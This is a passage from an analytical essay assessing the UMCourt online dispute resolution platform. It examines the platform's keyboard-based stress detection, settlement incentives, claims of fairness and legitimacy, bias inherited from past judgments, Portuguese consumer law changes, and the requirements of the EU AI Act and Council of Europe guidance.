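A significant difference between two conditions doesn't mean that the software can detect whether one person is stressed at a given moment. People usually get faster as they learn a new program, and this could be mistaken for stress. Someone who is both stressed and tired might appear normal, because the two states change mouse and keyboard use in opposite directions.

The 2014 book describes another experiment, in which participants played a manufacturer and a retailer in a negotiation game while the researchers put them under stress and recorded how they used the mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. According to Ashley and Savelka, the results suggest that stressed players did worse, changed their conflict style more often and made hasty decisions. This supports the idea that stress matters in a negotiation, but the experiment did not test whether telling a mediator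 about the stress would improve the result.

More recent work on typing gives reason for caution. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) deals with systems that recognise people by how long they hold each key and pause between keys. It summarises earlier findings that such systems become less accurate when the keyboard or surroundings change or the user is tired.

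This evidence is indirect, because the systems identify users rather than measure stress. But they rely on some of the same signals, which would be subject to the same disturbances in a dispute that lasts for weeks. A party might write one answer on an office computer and the next on a laptop on a train. To separate stress from these effects, the software would at least need a record of how each person normally types on each device. The 19 people in the stress study are too few to show how well the software would work across ages, disabilities and types of equipment.

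### Better offers for a party in difficulty

The team wanted UMCourt to respond to these signals. If a party stops cooperating and starts to avoid the conflict, the platform proposes something better for that party, which should keep it in the talks. The genetic algorithm paper extends the idea to a party whose state, including stress, is getting worse. The mediator can then make a "jump" to a settlement from the group that favours that party.

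Adjusting a proposal in favour of a party who avoids negotiating could keep a useful negotiation going, but it also rewards withdrawal. Suppose a worker and an employer are discussing a settlement of 7,650, and the employer ignores two proposals. The platform detects avoidance and proposes 6,900. The employer has saved 750 by staying silent, at the expense of the worker, who answered every time. If both sides know the rule, neither has much reason to cooperate.

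Carneiro and colleagues rejected questionnaires partly because people could fake their answers, but ignoring a message is even easier than faking an answer. Stress may be harder to fake, though a party who knew the signals could type faster or press harder on the screen. The software could also harm an honest party by misreading the other person, for example by mistaking the effects of a new keyboard for stress.

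Jumping to a settlement that favours one party has another drawback. The genetic algorithm first proposes the settlement with the highest mean utility of all those it has found. Any jump from there to another of these settlements leaves the mean the same or lower, so the other parties together lose at least as much as the favoured party gains.

One argument for a better offer is that it would only correct a disadvantage, since the game suggests that stressed people may bargain badly. But the platform would need a measure of how much they had lost through stress, and none of the measurements show this. Carneiro and colleagues also suggest pausing the talks or passing all messages through the platform until the stressed party calms down. Both measures give that person time to recover without taking money from the other side. A pause can still favour a party who gains from delay, such as an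 employer who owes wages, so the mediator would need to limit its length.

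## Judging whether the process is fair and legitimate

The UMCourt team hoped the platform would help people with good claims who never pursue them. Carneiro and Novais argue that people with small claims often give up because a lawsuit is slow, expensive or frightening, and so lose a basic right.

### What the authors claimed and what they measured

Carneiro and Novais divide the costs of a dispute into direct costs (such as legal fees), lost working time, damaged relationships and emotional strain. They expect online tools to reduce all four. For example, someone who spends 20 hours on a dispute loses whatever they would have produced in that time, and might lose less by taking part from the workplace. They also expect better information to increase trust, and want outcomes "in line with those a judge would reach", a phrase they take from earlier researchers.

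They call their paper descriptive, and its only measurements concern how stress and fatigue change the use of a mouse and keyboard. Across the UMCourt papers, the evidence for the main claims is as follows:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Cheaper and faster | Arguments about the cost of litigation, but no measured costs or times |
| Better-informed parties | More and faster agreements in tests with students and teachers, without a control group |
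| More trust | The authors' stated conviction |
| Settlements close to a judge's decision | Settlements close to past cases that the participants had just seen |

The claim about cost is plausible for people who would otherwise go to court. But Andrade and colleagues chose consumer law because Portuguese buyers usually give up, so the alternative for these buyers is often to get nothing. Suppose a buyer has a right to a free washing machine repair that would otherwise cost 150, and the seller offers 100 to settle. The offer is better than giving up but worse than what the law grants. An estimate of the court's decision is useful because it shows the buyer how much they would lose by settling.

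Carneiro and Novais also count privacy as a benefit, since a public lawsuit can damage a company's image. But UMCourt learned from court judgments, so keeping disputes out of court would leave it with fewer new judgments to learn from. Abbott and Elliott (2023) similarly write in *Putting the Artificial Intelligence in Alternative Dispute Resolution* that confidentiality leaves developers with few representative sets of past disputes.

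### Software as the neutral third party

In their 2014 survey, Carneiro and colleagues describe the goal of AI research in this field as software that acts as the third party, with no human guiding the talks or deciding the outcome. This electronic mediator or arbitrator would understand what the parties want and fear, and choose its strategy accordingly. Later, they write that replacing judges and lawyers is no longer the main purpose of research on AI and law, and they recommend decision support instead.

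The survey discusses electronic mediators and arbitrators together, although legitimacy depends heavily on whether they have the power to bind the parties. The authors do mention the risk of letting machines make binding decisions, citing Lodder and Zeleznikow.

Novais and his co-authors give two reasons against machine judges. The first is that machine judges are morally undesirable, a view they attribute mainly to lawyers. They think this would delay the use of the research's results but not stop the research itself. The second is that computers merely execute rules, while law requires interpretation. Legislators could try to remove the need for interpretation by writing more precise norms, but the authors doubt that anyone could manage the number of norms this would take.

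They support the second reason with the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room and receives cards with Chinese writing. The person follows rules for matching symbols and hands back replies that convince a Chinese observer, without understanding them.

The thought experiment does not show that a computer would be a bad judge. It assumes that the replies are as good as a Chinese speaker's, so the legal equivalent would be a machine that judges as well as a human judge but doesn't understand its judgments. Someone might well object to being judged by such a machine, but that would be a moral objection, and the authors had given moral objections little weight.

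### What language models have changed

The survey dealt with programs that applied rules written by people. Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can read a statute, suggest competing interpretations and apply one of them to new facts. In *Judge AI* (2025), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern.

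GPT-4o is far behind the models of late 2026, so the claim that computers cannot interpret norms is no longer a good practical argument against using them. But the experiment also shows a problem for a platform like UMCourt, because a program that follows precedent more faithfully than judges do may predict their decisions poorly.

Predicting outcomes is a separate skill, and software was already good at it in some fields. Abbott and Elliott cite a 2017 contest in which a system built by Cambridge researchers correctly predicted the outcomes of 87 percent of 775 financial ombudsman cases, while a group of 100 lawyers got 62 percent right. Those complaints were probably more alike than most court cases.

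*Robots in the Middle* (2024), by Jinzhe Tan and colleagues, compared mediation messages written by language models with messages written by people in 50 invented disputes. Evaluators who did not know the source rated the models' messages as equal or better in 84 percent of cases. Writing one good message is easier than leading a whole mediation, though. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in documents. A human arbitrator still reviews the draft decision.

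Even if software interpreted the law better than most judges, a losing party could still ask who gave it authority and who answers for its mistakes. Abbott and Elliott warn that opaque systems can undermine the right to a reasoned decision and the right to challenge it.

These objections are weaker for UMCourt, because its proposals did not bind anyone and a dissatisfied party could go to court. But this defence holds only if the party can afford a lawsuit. Suing may cost the buyer of the washing machine more than the machine itself, and then the platform's last proposal is final in practice.

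### Novais and the Portuguese courts

Novais has continued to speak about AI and law. According to CitDig, a group at Minho's law school, he took part in a colloquium at Portugal's Supreme Court of Justice on 11 May 2023. His contribution to the colloquium's book, the Supremo Tribunal de Justiça's *Tribunais e Inteligência Artificial* (2023), is titled, in translation, "How artificial intelligence is revolutionising law: a path of no return". The title sounds more confident than the 2014 survey, which called progress in the field slower than expected, but it does not show whether he had changed his mind about machine judges.

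Henrique Araújo, then the court's president, said in his opening speech that the intelligence behind judicial decisions would always belong to judges. He saw a role for AI in calculations, legal research, finding precedents and spotting logical contradictions. UMCourt had already attempted the calculations and the search for precedents.

Discussion in Portugal has since moved towards the conditions for using AI. The country's High Council for the Judiciary (CSM, 2026) published a speech from September 2025 that describes the future of AI in the courts as a question of "how" and no longer of "if". In an April 2026 opinion, the CSM lists the EU's AI Act and a 2025 ethics charter for Portugal's administrative and tax courts among the relevant rules. Council of Europe guidelines on generative AI in the courts require that people always have access to a human judge and that the output of these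 systems never be binding. These requirements are close to the decision support that Novais and his co-authors recommended, but they rest on a principle about who may judge, so better software would not make them unnecessary.

### A disputed question of consumer law

The consumer prototype shows how a program can hide a disagreement about the law. Portugal's 1996 consumer protection law defined consumers as "all to whom goods are supplied", which could include companies, but most legal scholars limited the term to individuals. Andrade and colleagues programmed the majority view, although they disagreed with it. They argued that a company buying something outside its own field for its own use, such as a small law firm buying a coffee machine for its staff, may be as poorly informed as any individual.

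According to the leading opinion on Decree-Law 67/2003, buyers had to ask for repair or replacement before asking for a lower price or cancellation. Andrade and colleagues thought that buyers should be free to choose, because suppliers had abused this fixed order. Article 4(5) of the decree supported their view, since it let consumers use any of these rights unless this was impossible or abusive. But the prototype made users follow the fixed order.

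Coding the majority view is sensible for predicting what a judge will probably decide, but it can mislead as advice. The law firm would learn that the consumer rules give it no claim, although a court might have accepted the authors' broader interpretation. UMCourt could have shown this uncertainty with its existing BATNA and WATNA calculations, using the broad definition for the firm's BATNA and the narrow one for its WATNA.

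Portugal has since replaced these rules. Decree-Law 84/2021, which applies to contracts made from January 2022, defines a consumer as a natural person acting outside their trade or profession. This settled the first question in favour of the majority view. For movable goods, the decree also puts repair and replacement first, with several exceptions. For example, a buyer can demand immediate replacement or cancel the contract if the defect appears within 30 days of delivery. The decree extended the warranty on new movable goods from two years to three, and buyers no longer have to report a defect within two months of finding it.

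The prototype offered only repair or replacement to the invented buyer who found a defect after four days, but that buyer could now cancel at once. It would also reject a claim from someone who reported a defect after three months, although that claim may now be valid.

This is the maintenance problem the authors warned about, and it affects the case base as well as the rules. The program would match new disputes to old judgments that rejected late complaints, and so suggest the wrong result. Each rule and case would need a record of the law it relies on, so that the program could flag them when that law changes.

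### Bias in past decisions

An estimate based on past judgments repeats their faults. Suppose judges have tended to award cleaners less than office workers for the same mistreatment. The platform would then give a cleaner a lower estimate, and she might settle for less. The estimate could still be accurate, because she would face the same judges. That is a good reason to show it to her, but not to propose it as a fair settlement.

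UMCourt could also have reinforced the bias. If the cleaner accepted 5,000 when an unbiased judge would have awarded 6,000, her agreement would raise the score of the case behind the proposal, even if she agreed only because she couldn't afford a lawsuit. The human neutral in the consumer version would be unlikely to notice, because the pattern only appears across hundreds of disputes and the neutral reviews one proposal at a time. The team could have reduced this risk by scoring court confirmations separately from the parties' agreements and by regularly comparing the estimates for different groups.

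Zeleznikow later examined such problems in *Online Dispute Resolution: Ethics and Governance* (2022). He considers rules and past cases relatively transparent, because people can inspect them, while machine learning often gives answers without adequate reasons. UMCourt does well by this standard, since users could see why the program had selected a case. But the cleaner would see only cases similar to her own, which would not show that office workers had received more.

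His account of Split-Up, the divorce program, shows how much depends on which cases the developers choose. They used 103 ordinary, unreported judgments, which doctoral students, not lawyers, converted into a database. The developers excluded cases whose results they considered unfair and cases that stopped the neural networks from learning. Family Court judges later told them that the latter came from a "rogue judge" who often contradicted other judges.

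Excluding those cases made sense for predicting what a typical judge would do. But a couple could still have come before the rogue judge, so an estimate of the worst result in court should have included those cases. The method is also risky in general, because a judge who disagrees with the others may be right. A program that drops such decisions because they are hard to learn would make the majority view look more certain than it is.

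Zeleznikow separates the fairness of a procedure from the fairness of its results. For a rule-based system, he would test the procedure by checking whether the designers modelled the legislation correctly. To judge the results, he would ask experts to evaluate a series of outcomes. The UMCourt papers report neither check, and the first would probably have revealed that the printed compensation rule omits years of service.

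### Unequal digital skills

Carneiro and Novais recognise that online tools can favour one side. For instance, a party who pays for internet access by the hour pays more with every round of bargaining. Yet they conclude that people in rural areas and people with few resources may benefit especially. A farmer with a good connection does benefit, by saving a trip to court, but a neighbour without one may be worse off than before.

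In a labour dispute, a personnel manager who works at a computer all day might face a worker who has only a phone. UMCourt's bargaining rules favoured parties who wrote their own proposals, and the manager would find this easier. In their *Technical Study on Online Dispute Resolution Mechanisms* for the Council of Europe, Hörnle, Hewitson and Chernohorenko (2018) apply the principle of equality of arms, that each side must have an equal opportunity to present its case. They warn that technology produces more material to read, so short deadlines may harm a small business whose only director has to deal with everything. They recommend a paper-based alternative or affordable legal representation.

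According to Zeleznikow, residents of British Columbia, Canada, must take certain kinds of dispute to the online Civil Resolution Tribunal, which has no paper version, although they can get help with internet access. He thinks the tribunal succeeded mainly because its use is compulsory. If so, we can learn little from its success about whether people would choose it.

In court, a wealthy party can hire a better lawyer. A platform that explains the law may reduce this advantage but put people with weak computer skills at a greater disadvantage. The UMCourt papers do not measure either effect. A useful test would compare the settlements that people with strong and weak computer skills reach on similar claims. Zeleznikow worries that people without lawyers could end up with "second class" justice. This would be hard to notice if the number of agreements were the only measure of success.

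### European standards

In 2016 Zeleznikow and Noam Ebner compared the governance of ODR to the "wild west". The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) has since issued more specific advice. Its *Guidelines on Online Alternative Dispute Resolution* (2023) cover mediation, conciliation and negotiation, but not arbitration, and treat AI as a complement to human mediators. Their list of useful AI techniques matches the 2014 survey by Novais and his co-authors almost word for word.

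UMCourt's basic design fits the guidelines well. They call for voluntary participation and continued access to the courts, and UMCourt's users could leave the talks and sue. Other features would need to change:

- Parties should know in advance what role AI plays in resolving the dispute. UMCourt would have to tell them that a change in their behaviour could change the next proposal.
- Parties should be able to have the material they submitted deleted. UMCourt stored disputes that ended in a judgment so that it could reuse them.
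- Nobody should record any part of an online session. The team's video cameras would be acceptable only if the software analysed the images without keeping them, and perhaps not even then.

CEPEJ also advises providers to offer vulnerable people an impartial helper who is separate from the mediator. UMCourt could offer this help instead of adjusting the proposal in favour of a party in difficulty.

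The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes further because it is binding. It classifies AI as high-risk if it helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or if it has a similar use in alternative dispute resolution. A recital, part of the Act's introductory text, limits this to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. A mediation service that used UMCourt to produce binding settlements could well fall into this category, but a calculator that a worker used alone at home probably would not.

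Providers of high-risk systems must state how accurate their systems are and how they tested them. UMCourt's published results would not have met this requirement because they include no accuracy figure for its estimates. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act's rules on emotion recognition would affect the stress measurements. They cover systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the way a person types. Fatigue does not count as an emotion under the Act, so detecting it is less of a problem. Stress is harder to classify because it is both a physical and an emotional state.

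If stress does count as an emotion, the platform could face a ban. Since February 2025, the Act has prohibited emotion recognition in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Carneiro and Novais had suggested that people could save time by taking part in a dispute from their workplace. If a worker did so in a dispute with their employer, and the software measured the worker's stress through the keyboard, the ban might apply.
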